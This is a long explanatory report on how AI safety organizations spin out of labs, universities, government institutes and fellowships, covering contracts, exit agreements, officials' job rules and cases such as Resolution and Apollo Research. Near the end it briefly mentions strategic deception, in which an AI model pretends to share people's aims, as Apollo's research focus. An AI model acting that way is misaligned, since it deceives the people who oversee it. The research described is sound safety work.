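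English courts enforce a non-compete if it is reasonable, meaning that it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than necessary. Non-competes of three to twelve months are common. A company may also put a leaver on garden leave, during which the person is still employed and paid but does no work and can't start elsewhere. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain. The British government consulted between November 2025 and February 2026 on options that included limiting the length of non-competes and banning them, but courts will keep applying the reasonableness test until a new statute takes effect.

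A safety charity might not count as a competitor, depending on how the founder's contract defines the term. A charity that trains models is more likely to count as one than a charity that writes policy papers. The founder can ask the company to confirm in writing that it has no objection. A founder who would rather not ask should at least have a lawyer read the clause before starting the organization.

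Employers can own more of their employees' evening projects than the employees expect. In California, section 2870 of the Labor Code protects an employee's own inventions, but not those that relate to the employer's business or planned research. At a company that does AI safety research, that exception covers nearly any AI safety project. Jain paid for some computing power himself while he was still at DeepMind, but that alone would not have made the results his under either legal system. Whether Google has any claim depends on his contract and duties.

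A founder can avoid most of this by writing new code, working from published papers, returning every device and recording when each piece was written. The founder needs the company's permission for unfinished papers. Brundage was working on a framework for levels of AI when he left OpenAI and hoped to publish it jointly with the company.

A California law in force since January 2026 limits confidentiality agreements at frontier developers. Developers may not use contracts to stop staff who manage the most serious safety risks from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The law protects reports to officials, but it does not permit staff to publish what they know.

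### Equity and OpenAI's exit agreements

Lab employees often receive much of their pay as equity (shares or similar rights) that vests, or becomes theirs, in stages over several years. Someone who leaves loses whatever hasn't vested. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 over fears about where AI was heading, two months before his first equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He said he no longer stood to gain from raising the company's valuation. A founder who needed savings to live on might reasonably have waited the two months.

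People who own vested equity in a private company can usually sell it only when the company arranges a sale, called a tender offer. A founder can sell then, give the equity away, or keep it and disclose it, but owning equity in a lab can bias anyone who evaluates that lab. Many stock option plans give departing employees only about three months to buy their shares.

OpenAI used vested equity to keep former staff quiet. Its exit agreement contained a **non-disparagement clause**, a promise not to criticize the company. On 17 May 2024 Vox reported that the clause lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, according to the passage reproduced in Willison (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign. He said he wanted to remain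 free to criticize the company, and he estimated that the equity he was giving up made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had signed when he joined. He later founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI.

The story came out days after two leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced that they were leaving. Altman replied on 18 May that OpenAI had never used the provision and that he hadn't known about it, as Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Altman apologized and said the provision should never have been in any document. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

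On 22 May, Vox published leaked documents that made this account harder to believe. Altman had signed papers, dated 10 April 2023, that gave the company holding OpenAI's equity wide powers to cancel a former employee's holdings. Kwon had signed a letter requiring a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units. Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know. He may not have read the clause, since chief executives sign many long documents, but because he signed the papers, not knowing about it would be hard to excuse.

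The leaked emails also show how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days, and when people asked for more time to find a lawyer, OpenAI staff warned them that their equity was at stake. One person who hired a lawyer was then warned that he couldn't take part in future tender offers if he didn't sign. That would have left him with equity he might never be able to sell.

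Altman and other executives answered questions about the contract at a staff meeting that same day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms they had agreed to, according to NBC Los Angeles, and it removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

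OpenAI did not release former employees from agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticize each other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore says that the company released a majority of past employees, not all. The letter of 23 May also left the threat about tender offers unresolved, although a spokesperson said that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price. In June, OpenAI told staff that current and former employees would be able to sell on equal terms.

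In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers took the dispute to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects people who report wrongdoing to it, and asked it to act on OpenAI's agreements, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. On 1 August, Grassley (2024), a US senator, wrote to Altman to ask whether the company had removed the restrictive terms and to request copies of the new ones. Fortune (2025) reported that when twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2025, one of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices. Markov had first-hand knowledge, but by then he worked at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI.

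Like OpenAI, Anthropic had used such clauses, putting them in some severance agreements. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that anyone who had signed one was free to say so.

An organization like AVERI could hardly operate if its director had signed the original OpenAI agreement and the company enforced it. People planning to leave should therefore ask for the exit papers before they resign, and have a lawyer read them before any deadline starts to run. Those who have already signed can ask for a written release. Funders can ask every founder whether a promise to a lab limits what they may say. If a founder can't answer, such a promise probably exists.

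### Colleagues, models, pay and legal form

The law on recruiting is strictest while the founder is still employed. In both California and England, managers who recruit their own team before leaving risk a claim that they broke their duty to the employer. The safe order is to resign, leave, and only then invite people, without using the company's messaging system or confidential salary information. In England the founder may also have to wait for a non-solicitation clause to expire. Some of these clauses forbid hiring as well as soliciting, so they apply even if the colleague approached the founder first.

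Brundage made an open call in his departure post, which he published while still employed. It linked to a form for possible co-founders, assistants and organizations willing to host him, so he could reach colleagues without singling any of them out. He also said that he had never started a nonprofit and needed help, which may be part of why AVERI took 15 months to appear. Christiano, whose organization had only one person, took three months to announce it.

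A new organization has none of the lab's models or computing power, but Christiano's theoretical work needed neither. Sampura plans to compare its judge with ones built on OpenAI's and Google's models, which any customer can pay to use. When a project needs more, the former employer may be willing to help. OpenAI offered Brundage's new effort funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones, and promised not to review his work before publication. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because the help might make him less independent, or appear to. Kahn doesn't list OpenAI among AVERI's funders, though AVERI takes donations from current and former lab employees who aren't executives.

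A nonprofit can rarely match a lab's pay. AVERI's planned budget of $464,000 per person has to cover rent, travel, management and benefits as well as salary, and nonprofits have no equity to offer. Their founders have to recruit people who would accept lower pay for the freedom to publish, or who have already made enough money at a lab.

An organization's legal form depends on what the work costs and who will pay for it. Anthropic's founders wanted to train frontier models, which takes more money than donors were likely to give, and investors want shares. Brundage calls AVERI a think tank and says it won't do audits itself. He expects accounting firms, testing companies or start-ups to sell them. Someone who plans to sell audits has a better reason to form a company, as Apollo did. However, a company is more likely than a charity to count as a competitor under an English contract, and its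 investors will want proof that the founders own what they are selling.

### Disagreement as a cause of spin-outs

Economists have studied why people leave successful firms to start new ones in the same industry. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) sorts the older explanations into three groups. Employees may keep a valuable discovery secret because they doubt their employer would reward them for it. The employer may know about the idea but have less use for it than a new firm would, perhaps because it would reduce the employer's existing sales. Employees of a good firm may also learn how the business works and set up on their own.

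Klepper and Thompson argue that these explanations miss what happened in many leading cases. They traced the nine leading spin-outs from early American car makers, and eight began with a dispute. Ransom Olds gave a wealthy investor control of his company to pay for its move into cars. A clash with the investor and his son over whether to build larger cars forced Olds out in 1904, and he founded Reo. Two of his former colleagues left after the investor's family withdrew support for a car the two had proposed. The semiconductor firm Fairchild, which grew out of a dispute at an earlier firm, produced 24 spin-outs of its own.

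In *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (2005), an earlier version of this explanation, Klepper and Thompson concede that rational people who talk to each other shouldn't be able to go on disagreeing, because each should treat the other's opinion as evidence until their views meet. Their later model gets around this by assuming that some managers are bad at judging the ideas employees bring them. In the model, like-minded people found a firm, then receive different evidence about where it should go. Sharing the evidence brings their views closer, but a manager who can't tell how good an idea is will give it too little weight. The employee leaves if outsiders can judge the idea better and it is worth more than the cost of starting a firm.

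Sampura is a very good example of this. Jain and his colleagues saw the same result but disagreed about whether to continue. An outside funder then thought more of the idea than the team had, and perhaps more than Jain had, since it offered more than he had asked for. It is too early to say whether the team underrated the idea or the funder overrated it. The judge may turn out no better than one run entirely by AI, and Jain and Jacob accept that possibility.

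Anthropic also fits this pattern, if Amodei's account is right. Its founders were senior people who disagreed with the leadership about strategy, left together and found backers who shared their view. In this respect they resemble the car makers more than Christiano or Brundage do.

The theory explains ARC and AVERI less well. Christiano said he left for an opportunity, not because of a disagreement. He has since accepted a seat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, and on its safety committee. He will also be a non-voting observer on the company's own board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. This is only weak evidence that there was no disagreement, since one could have been resolved in five years. Brundage did disagree with OpenAI about publishing, but his wish to be independent fits better with the older idea that some work is worth less to the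 employer than to a new organization, because an audit standard written by OpenAI would persuade few people, however well its managers could judge it.

A related model, in which people leave to continue something old that the parent company is giving up, may suit safety staff better than the original. Thompson and Chen (2011) point out in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology* that this happens often. Jain's project was one example. Campbell's farewell message expresses the same kind of loss, although she was not announcing a new organization. If this is common among safety staff, we should expect new safety organizations when a lab closes or merges a safety team.

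Klepper and Thompson also report that spin-outs are more common around acquisitions and changes of chief executive, and that the rate tends to rise until a firm is about 14 years old. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and soon reinstated him, and many safety staff left over the following year. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. OpenAI is only about ten years old and Anthropic about five, so if they follow this pattern, most of their spin-outs may be still to come. However, the pattern comes mainly from manufacturers, and one turbulent year at OpenAI is weak evidence that it holds for AI labs.

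Disagreement alone doesn't produce an organization. Coxon left Anthropic in protest, and Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026 over its defence agreements, but a spin-out also requires an idea that somebody outside the lab will pay for. Not everyone who founds a firm has a rejected project in hand. *Jewels in the crown*, a study of employees who become entrepreneurs, says that Walt Disney did not leave his employer, an art studio, to exploit an existing project.

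These tests rely on the reasons founders chose to make public, which may be incomplete. Kwon said OpenAI's equity provision dated from 2019. If so, it was in place when Amodei and Christiano left, and either may have signed something that limited what he could say. Brundage left after OpenAI had dropped the provision, but he thanked Altman and Kwon for comments on drafts of his post, and he was considering OpenAI's offer of support at the time. People in that position tend to leave out their harshest reasons. One former OpenAI employee later wrote that distrust of the leadership was a significant factor in leaving but bad safety policies were not, a distinction that readers could not learn from an announcement about wanting more independence.

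The car makers' stories have the same weakness, since Klepper and Thompson relied partly on what the founders said about themselves. A founder whose proposal was rejected by the parent company has a reason to remember it as a good one. A funder considering a team from a lab can ask the team what the lab turned down, then ask someone who stayed at the lab the same question.

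## Leaving a university or a government institute

Academics and officials can resign as freely as lab employees, but they give up different things. A lab employee loses high pay and access to unreleased models. An academic loses a well-known affiliation, students and perhaps a job for life, and an official loses direct contact with the people who make policy. British officials may also need permission to take their next job.

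### What these employers give and restrict

People who have never heard of a small research group may still read its papers if a famous university's name is on them. Doctoral students do much of the work and often bring their own funding. A tenured professor can spend ten years on an idea that no donor likes.

In return, the group has to follow the university's rules. To hire someone, it needs an approved post, a public advertisement and a place on a pay scale that ends far below what an AI lab pays an engineer. Donations go into a university account and are subject to the finance office's rules. In the final report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), researcher Anders Sandberg jokingly defined one "Oxford" as the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to start spending a small grant that the funder and the university had already approved.

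A government institute mainly offers its staff access to policymaking and to leading AI models. *Reflections on AISI* recounts that within days of Geoffrey Irving joining AISI, colleagues wanted his help with the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. AISI's staff also get to use leading models early, which few nonprofits can count on.

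The AI Security Institute (AISI) was set up to avoid the slow hiring usual in civil services. It describes itself as a start-up inside government and has more than 100 technical staff. *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement that another AISI official was leaving to run a nonprofit, says the institute grew from dozens to hundreds of staff in about two years. Irving thought friction with the rest of government had also eased, because good results earned the institute more freedom. Bureaucracy is therefore a weaker reason for leaving AISI than for leaving most public bodies.

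Freedom to speak publicly is a stronger reason to leave a government institute. Academics can criticize almost anyone, but British civil servants have to stay politically impartial and normally need permission to speak to the media about their work. After Irving left AISI, an interviewer for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, asked him when AI development should slow down. He answered "Now", and added that it should have happened a while ago. A serving official could hardly say this in public unless it was government policy.

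### Ownership, grants, posts and students

The table gives the usual position in Britain. Universities differ, so a founder should read the university's intellectual property policy as well as the employment contract.

| What the founder wants to keep | At a university | At a government institute |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Authors usually keep the copyright | The Crown owns the copyright, but anyone can cite and build on published work |
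| Code and inventions | The university usually owns what staff make as part of their job; students often own their own work | The Crown owns them, but anyone can use code that is already under an open licence |
| Grants | The university holds them, and moving one needs its consent and the funder's | The budget is public money and stays |
| A part-time or honorary post | Common | Possible as an adviser |
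| Students and junior staff | Students stay enrolled; staff on grants depend on the grant | Staff stay unless they resign |

The easiest way to keep using university code is to get permission to publish it under an open licence before leaving. The new organization can then use it on the same terms as everyone else. If the code has to stay private, the founder needs a licence from the university's technology-transfer office, which manages its inventions. Data about people is harder to keep using, because participants may have agreed to let only the university use it. The new organization may need fresh consent, and will need its own ethical review for later studies.

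A grant to a professor is legally a grant to the university. A private foundation can treat it like a hosted team's grant, but British research councils normally pay only universities and a list of recognized research institutes, so a new charity usually can't take over one of their grants. A colleague can take charge of the project at the university instead, and may be able to pay the new organization for part of the work.

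The founder should talk to junior staff before talking to the funder. A postdoctoral researcher's contract often ends when the grant does, so moving the grant could end their job and perhaps their visa. A doctoral student can't move to a charity that doesn't award degrees. A founder who supervises one can keep an honorary post and go on supervising, or find a replacement, but a doctorate takes three or four years and many start-up grants are shorter. Founders should be wary of promising to supervise a student to the end unless they have a formal tie to the university.

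Honorary posts are also useful because they often come with a library account, an email address and the university's name. A paid part-time post needs more care, and its contract should specify which work belongs to which employer.

### GovAI and the Future of Humanity Institute

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew out of a research group at Yale University and moved to Oxford, where it was part of FHI. It became a nonprofit in 2021. In its relaunch announcement, GovAI said its core research would stay much the same, but its new structure gave it more flexibility to help people enter the field. It planned its first conference, prizes for student research and perhaps more policy advice. Over the next two years or so, it might also try making grants and offering scholarships. A university group can do all of these things, but it would probably need approval for each.

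GovAI left Oxford gradually. It worked from the same building as FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that served as its temporary fiscal sponsor. GovAI's acting director, Ben Garfinkel, was still a research fellow at FHI, where he led the AI governance team. Some of the core staff, such as the economist Anton Korinek, were professors at other universities. This arrangement let GovAI hire and spend outside Oxford's systems without asking its staff to give up their academic careers. It also made it hard for outsiders to tell which organization Garfinkel was speaking for.

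When it relaunched, GovAI published its governance structure and its approach to conflicts of interest on its website. Several of its leaders and advisers had potential conflicts. Its founder and president, Allan Dafoe, ran a strategy and governance team at DeepMind. Two of its five advisory board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, sat on OpenAI's board, and a third, Ajeya Cotra, worked at Open Philanthropy, one of GovAI's funders. Garfinkel led the organization while Dafoe advised it and collaborated on research, which was a sensible division, although a founder who picked much of the team will have influence whatever his title. An advisory board can't dismiss a director, so during the sponsorship the sponsor's board held that legal power.

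FHI's later history suggests what might have happened if GovAI had stayed. According to FHI's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. GovAI was advertising for a chief of staff and research fellows when it relaunched, and it would probably have struggled to fill those roles under the freeze.

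A group inside a university depends on a faculty that may have no interest in its subject, and donors who like its work can't overrule that faculty. A hiring freeze is a good reason to start planning an exit, because leaving early gives the group time to find its own funders and staff. GovAI had more than two years to do this between its relaunch and FHI's closure. Moving to another Oxford department might also have worked for GovAI, and FHI's account of its closure is one side of a long dispute.

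### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and one of the most cited scientists in AI, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. It began inside Mila, the Quebec AI institute Bengio had founded, which remained its operating partner after the launch. LawZero counts as a spin-out because its main project was under way before it launched. In February 2025, Bengio and several colleagues had published a proposal for a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.

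Bengio kept his professorship. Scientists that well known can lead a new organization and keep a university post because both institutions want to be associated with them. The arrangement also suits a project that needs more researchers for a few years than a professor's group can easily hire. It works less well for students, whose supervisor may also be their next employer. LawZero's wider circle includes people with full-time jobs elsewhere, such as Geoffrey Irving, whose LawZero profile gives his post at AISI.

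### The rules for British officials

The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* cover jobs that civil servants take after leaving government. They apply to every grade and to people on fixed-term contracts. A committee known as ACOBA advised on the most senior cases until October 2025. *ACOBA's closure* (2025) announced that officials' applications would go to the Civil Service Commission from 13 October. According to Stuart's *Advising on exits* (2025), departments handle the vast majority of applications themselves, and the commission planned to start auditing this work in 2026.

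| Grade | How long the rules apply | When to apply | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the Senior Civil Service | One year, exceptionally two | If a trigger applies | The department |
| Deputy directors and directors | Two years | If a trigger applies | The department |
| Directors general and permanent secretaries | Two years | For every new post | Usually the prime minister, on the commission's advice |

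Officials have to apply if, in their last two years, they worked on policy that affects the new employer, made regulatory decisions about it or dealt with it in their job. They also have to apply if they have seen its competitors' commercially sensitive information or will lobby the government on its behalf.

These triggers are hard to apply to a founder, because nobody can have had official dealings with an organization that doesn't exist yet. But the founder may have dealt with its future partners. AISI's Alignment Team, for example, worked with Timaeus before people from both groups founded Resolution. An official in that position should ask the department's human resources staff, who advise on doubtful cases, and keep a written record of the answer.

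Cabinet Office guidance allows a shorter application form for academic posts, unpaid work and charity trusteeships, but requires the full form for a paid executive job at a charity. Someone who sets up a consultancy has to apply again for each client, so founders who plan to live on consulting work until their first grant arrives may have to submit several applications.

Applicants may not sign a contract or announce the job before they have the final decision. ACOBA (2025) treated one such case as a breach. Professor Monks, a scientist at the energy department, applied on 12 June 2025 for approval to take a role at the Henry Royce Institute, a research body. The institute announced the appointment on 15 July, while the application was still open. Under the guidance, the commission will publish breaches on its website and in its annual report, which would hurt a new organization that wants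 the government to trust it.

This rule affects fundraising and recruitment, since both involve telling people about the plan. Irving did not name his new nonprofit or any partners in his farewell post. An official who is still waiting for a decision should probably say even less in public. Officials can apply for advice at any stage before the announcement, so it makes sense to do so as soon as the plan is definite enough to describe.

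The standard conditions bar directors general and above from ever using privileged information from their time in office and from working on bids for government money. They also normally bar them from lobbying the government for two years. Permanent secretaries must also wait at least three months before starting a new role. Conditions for junior officials depend on the case, and a return to an earlier profession counts in their favour, which helps researchers who joined government from a university or a lab.

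In practice, the terms for less senior people can be fairly light. DSIT (2026), the department that housed AISI at the time, published its decisions on four officials who left between January and March 2026. One was Liam Wilkinson, its head of AI incubation, who moved to the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization. All four started their new jobs 5 to 18 days after leaving. The department told them not to use privileged information and banned them from lobbying, three for one year and one for two. The list ends before Irving left, so it doesn't show what terms he and his colleagues received. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) describes the department as scrapped, so people leaving AISI should check who will decide their case.

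The lobbying ban matters much more to a policy organization than to a technical one. Under the ban, a former official can publish research, answer a formal consultation and accept an invitation to a roundtable, but asking for a meeting or promoting the organization's views to a minister counts as lobbying. A founder bound by it needs a colleague who can lobby without using the founder's contacts. A ban on bids would be a nuisance for anyone leaving AISI, because AISI gives grants for safety research.

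### Resolution

Three people from AISI and four from Timaeus launched Resolution, then called Sequent, in June 2026. Irving had earlier worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind, and at OpenAI he hired METR's founder, Beth Barnes. Daniel Murfet had already left a tenured post in pure mathematics to work at Timaeus.

The organization wants stronger grounds for trusting a smarter-than-human AI system before anyone trains one. Its founders think labs mostly react to problems they can already see, using methods that may fail without warning. They hope to find those grounds through several kinds of theory and experiment, and they want AI systems to do much of the research.

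Resolution gave several reasons for putting all this in one large organization. Small nonprofits that work on alignment theory haven't yet changed how labs train their largest models, and they can't afford the engineers needed to automate research. A large organization can also spread the cost of security over many projects. Labs may soon withhold their best models from outsiders who can't protect them, so groups without good security could be unable to do the research. Fundraising should also be easier, since a donor can make one large grant instead of many small ones.

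The founders also expect different lines of research to help each other. Timaeus's research might show when in training it is easiest to influence a model's behaviour, but not what that behaviour should be. AISI's team worked on scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people supervise more capable ones, and this work might show what the behaviour should be. If superintelligence is a few years away, and the two groups compared notes only every six months, they would have few chances to do so before it arrived.

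The security argument seems the best of these, because security is a fixed cost that small organizations struggle to pay. The argument about sharing ideas supports putting people in the same building more than it supports having one organization employ them. Resolution's main office is in Berkeley, but it also has researchers in London and Melbourne, who will get less of this benefit. Resolution's size may also make it harder for smaller groups to hire, as its founders acknowledged.

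They considered joining a lab, which would have given them access to models, security and a view of how training was going. They gave two reasons for staying outside. The first was "We might need to yell", meaning that if their research turns up only obstacles, they can say so more loudly from outside. The second was that safety research at labs has narrowed to too few approaches, and that urgent work tends to pull people away from anything else. When Irving left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety work he cared about belonged inside an AI company, but he now calls that view "a bad take".

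Clark agreed in *Import AI 461* that such an organization can raise the alarm if a lab does something dangerous. This is notable coming from a co-founder of Anthropic, though it is easy for a lab to welcome criticism before it happens. Resolution will need the labs' cooperation. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he hopes to show them which training methods fail and which work, so that they can try the better ones on their own systems. A lab that dislikes Resolution's public statements could withhold its newest models, and the founders would then have to choose between speaking out and keeping access.

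Resolution has a federated structure to keep some of the strengths of small teams. A handful of research directors report to Irving, and each runs a division with wide freedom over its research, culture and hiring. The research areas will depend partly on which directors join.

The Agent Foundations team is one example of the disagreement this structure allows. It studies the basic theory of minds and decision-making, in the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations. Jeremy Gillen announced the team of five, which includes Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. He wrote that joining did not mean endorsing everything else at Resolution. He had worried that its work on automating research might make AI more capable in general, though his best guess was that it would not. He also thinks that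 delaying or stopping the race to superintelligence generally matters more than technical safety research.

It is a good sign that a new team could publish this. The harder test will come when two divisions want the same money or computing power, or when one thinks another's work is dangerous. Every director reports to Irving, so he will presumably have to settle these disputes.

Resolution was called Sequent for its first two weeks. After the launch, the founders learned that a friend and former colleague had started a company with the same name about a month earlier. That company works on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software does what it should, so people could easily have confused the two. The founders talked to the company and then renamed their own organization. Resolution said the new name refers to a method of proof in logic and to a technique in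 geometry for smoothing out singular points.

Changing a name that early is easy, although Clark's newsletter and other coverage of the launch still use the old one. A search a few months before the launch would have found nothing, because the other company hadn't launched yet. Founders should search again in the last week and ask a few people who know the field well. Officials who must keep their plans quiet until they get approval may have fewer people to ask.

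Resolution has grown quickly since then. In an appeal for a chief operating officer, published in *Open Thread 445* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Resolution said that in its first couple of months it had won its grant from Coefficient Giving, merged with Timaeus, found an office and grown to nearly 30 staff. That is about three-quarters of the lower end of its two-year target, but part of the growth came from the merger.

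Resolution is unusual in having so much money and so many staff before hiring someone to run operations. METR already had a chief of staff when it separated from ARC. Resolution wanted an operational co-founder who would help Irving raise more money and decide how to divide it among research projects. Many of the habits that such a person would normally shape will exist before they arrive. Pay should make recruitment easier, since Resolution says it pays well above what universities and nonprofits usually do.

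### AISI's Alignment Team after the departures

Resolution said in its launch post that more researchers from the Alignment Team would follow the three founders. It is unclear how many stayed at the AI Security Institute (AISI). In October 2026, AISI still listed Alignment as a department on its jobs page, with one vacancy for someone to lead work on the risks of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). In the advertisement, AISI describes a new team that will study how agents could cause harm and what the government could do about it. This is quite different from the mathematical theory that Irving's group worked on.

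A separate Alignment Red Team, which tests models for signs of misaligned behaviour, was also hiring. MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team* lists Robert Kirk as the team's acting lead. AISI therefore still does alignment-related research, but these pages suggest that more of it now concerns testing and practical safeguards.

The Alignment Project, the grant fund the team ran, may have lost more. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute, and led to about 60 grants totalling £27 million. The government announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) said in February that a second round was due to open. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

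The departures could explain the postponement, since running a fund like this takes experts who can judge the proposals, but much else changed at AISI in the same months. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, went back to the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Henry de Zoete, a government adviser on AI, replaced him in August. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that Leung, who had been chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September. A new director or a new department could have postponed the round for reasons unrelated to the departures.

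Irving said he would remain an adviser to AISI, and the advertisement for the new team on AI agents lists him as one. He also invited experienced researchers to apply for his old job, and in October the institute was still asking for expressions of interest from possible research directors. An adviser can help choose a successor and explain old decisions, but he has no time to look after 60 grants. The fund had promised its grantees support from an expert in the Alignment Team. When people who run a grant programme leave together, their employer should decide before their last day who will take over each grant.

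## Founding an organization from a fellowship cohort

Founders who meet on a fellowship rarely have to negotiate an exit, but they start with no salary and no legal entity, and funders seldom know their work. The fellowship's main benefit is the chance to find co-founders.

### How a cohort acts as a parent

A founder who recruits from a fellowship cohort benefits from the fellowship's screening. However, mentors mostly look for fellows who can help with their research. They have little reason to check whether someone can manage staff or raise money.

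Fellows in a cohort see each other work. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thinks starting an organization is hard partly because the founders need to know and trust each other. MATS quotes him as saying that the fellowship let people follow each other's research "without having to commit to anything in particular". His cohort, in the winter of 2022–23, had 58 scholars and 17 mentors. The cohort spent six weeks online and then two months in Berkeley, where the scholars ran study groups and gave short talks every week. Colleagues at a company can learn as much about each other, but their employer may object if they plan to leave together.

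Mentors also influence what fellows research, though often loosely. Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus both worked under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in a group that studied deceptive AI. Hobbhahn's organization, Apollo, made deception its main subject, but Timaeus didn't. Even Hobbhahn's published work during the fellowship was about how neural networks store what they learn.

Fellows also meet funders, or people funders listen to. Ryan Kidd of MATS writes in *AI safety undervalues founders* that grantmakers often visit the field's shared offices in Berkeley and London. He says that without a workshop he attended in the winter of 2021–22, he would probably have struggled to make the contacts that let MATS grow.

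Shorter programmes can also provide some of the help that a longer fellowship gives founders. The founders of Geodesic Research and Asymmetric Security took part in programmes run by Apart Research, which offers weekend hackathons and a fellowship. A weekend is enough to interest someone in a problem, but it is too short for them to learn much about how a potential co-founder handles a difficult period.

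### From a project to the first hires

In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Hobbhahn suggests that two to five people work together for half a year with independent funding. If they get on and find a good research agenda, they can make the arrangement permanent; if not, they can disband with no hard feelings. He thinks a fellowship is a great place to start this trial. The table lists the usual steps, although founders often take them in a different order.

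| Step | What the founders decide | A good reason to stop or wait |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship project | Whether the question is worth years of work | The mentor supplied most of the ideas |
| Extension funding | Whether to apply with a shared plan | The mentor won't endorse the plan |
| First joint paper | Whether to go on working together | One person did nearly all the work |
| Fiscal sponsor | Whether to hold money as a group | Someone is still applying for other jobs |
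| First grant | How much to ask for, and for how long | The funder likes the people but doubts the organization |
| First hires | Whether anyone has time to manage | The agenda still changes every month |

MATS offers an extension to fellows who want to continue their projects. In spring 2024 the extension lasted four months, and MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied. Applicants needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and outside funding, which generally came from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a smaller grantmaker. A future founder who wants the extension therefore has to win a grant from a likely funder of the new organization while still on the fellowship.

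The extension is also a better test of a team than the main programme, because mentors are less involved and fewer events structure the week. About three-quarters of the scholars published a paper, a blog post or code. Writing a paper together shows potential co-founders how they divide credit and whether they meet deadlines.

Immigration rules affect where teams form. Nearly half of the 36 scholars worked from a shared office in London. According to MATS, researchers can get a visa for up to six months of independent research in Britain, while the United States typically limits visits to three months. A team with members from several countries may therefore find it easier to start in London.

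Researchers with personal grants don't need a fiscal sponsor, because each can receive money separately. A group needs one when it wants a shared budget. Choosing a sponsor therefore also means that someone has to become the director, and the others have to accept that this person can turn down their spending.

The first grant to an organization is harder to get than a personal one. Ajeya Cotra replied to Hobbhahn's essay when she was the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical safety grants. She wrote that the funder had a "different and higher bar" for paying someone to start an organization than for paying for the same person's training or research. She said that, in the funder's experience, new organizations often brought complications, particularly those with younger founders, and that it had too few staff to settle on a policy.

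Hobbhahn proposed a standard starter package of, say, $250,000 to $500,000 for five people for six months. He argued that little would be lost even if more than half of the new organizations failed, because many of their staff would otherwise have had no job in AI safety. This argument seems right for a six-month trial but less convincing for an organization that continues for years with mediocre results, since its staff could by then have been useful elsewhere.

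Funding has become easier to find since he wrote. In 2026 MATS said that available funding was outpacing the field's capacity to use it, and that there were more promising ideas than people to manage them. This weakens Cotra's point about staff time more than her point about inexperienced founders, which doesn't depend on the amount of funding.

### Apollo Research

Hobbhahn was already active in AI safety when he joined the cohort. He was doing a doctorate in machine learning in Tübingen and working part-time for Epoch. In July 2022 he had received $30,103 for nine months of independent safety research, according to the grant record. He also lists a 2022 paper with METR's founder, Beth Barnes.

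He announced Apollo Research on 30 May 2023, a few months after the cohort's time in Berkeley. It focused mainly on strategic deception, in which an AI model pretends to share people's aims. Apollo wanted to eventually combine its behavioural tests with interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, but thought interpretability wasn't yet good enough to use on the most advanced models.

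Apollo had to explain how it differed from ARC Evals, the team that became METR. It described its approach as narrow and deep because it would start with deception, while ARC Evals tested a wide range of abilities. It added that a second team would be useful even if both did the same work, because they would be less likely to make the same mistakes. This is a reasonable argument for a second organization, but it gets weaker with each additional one.

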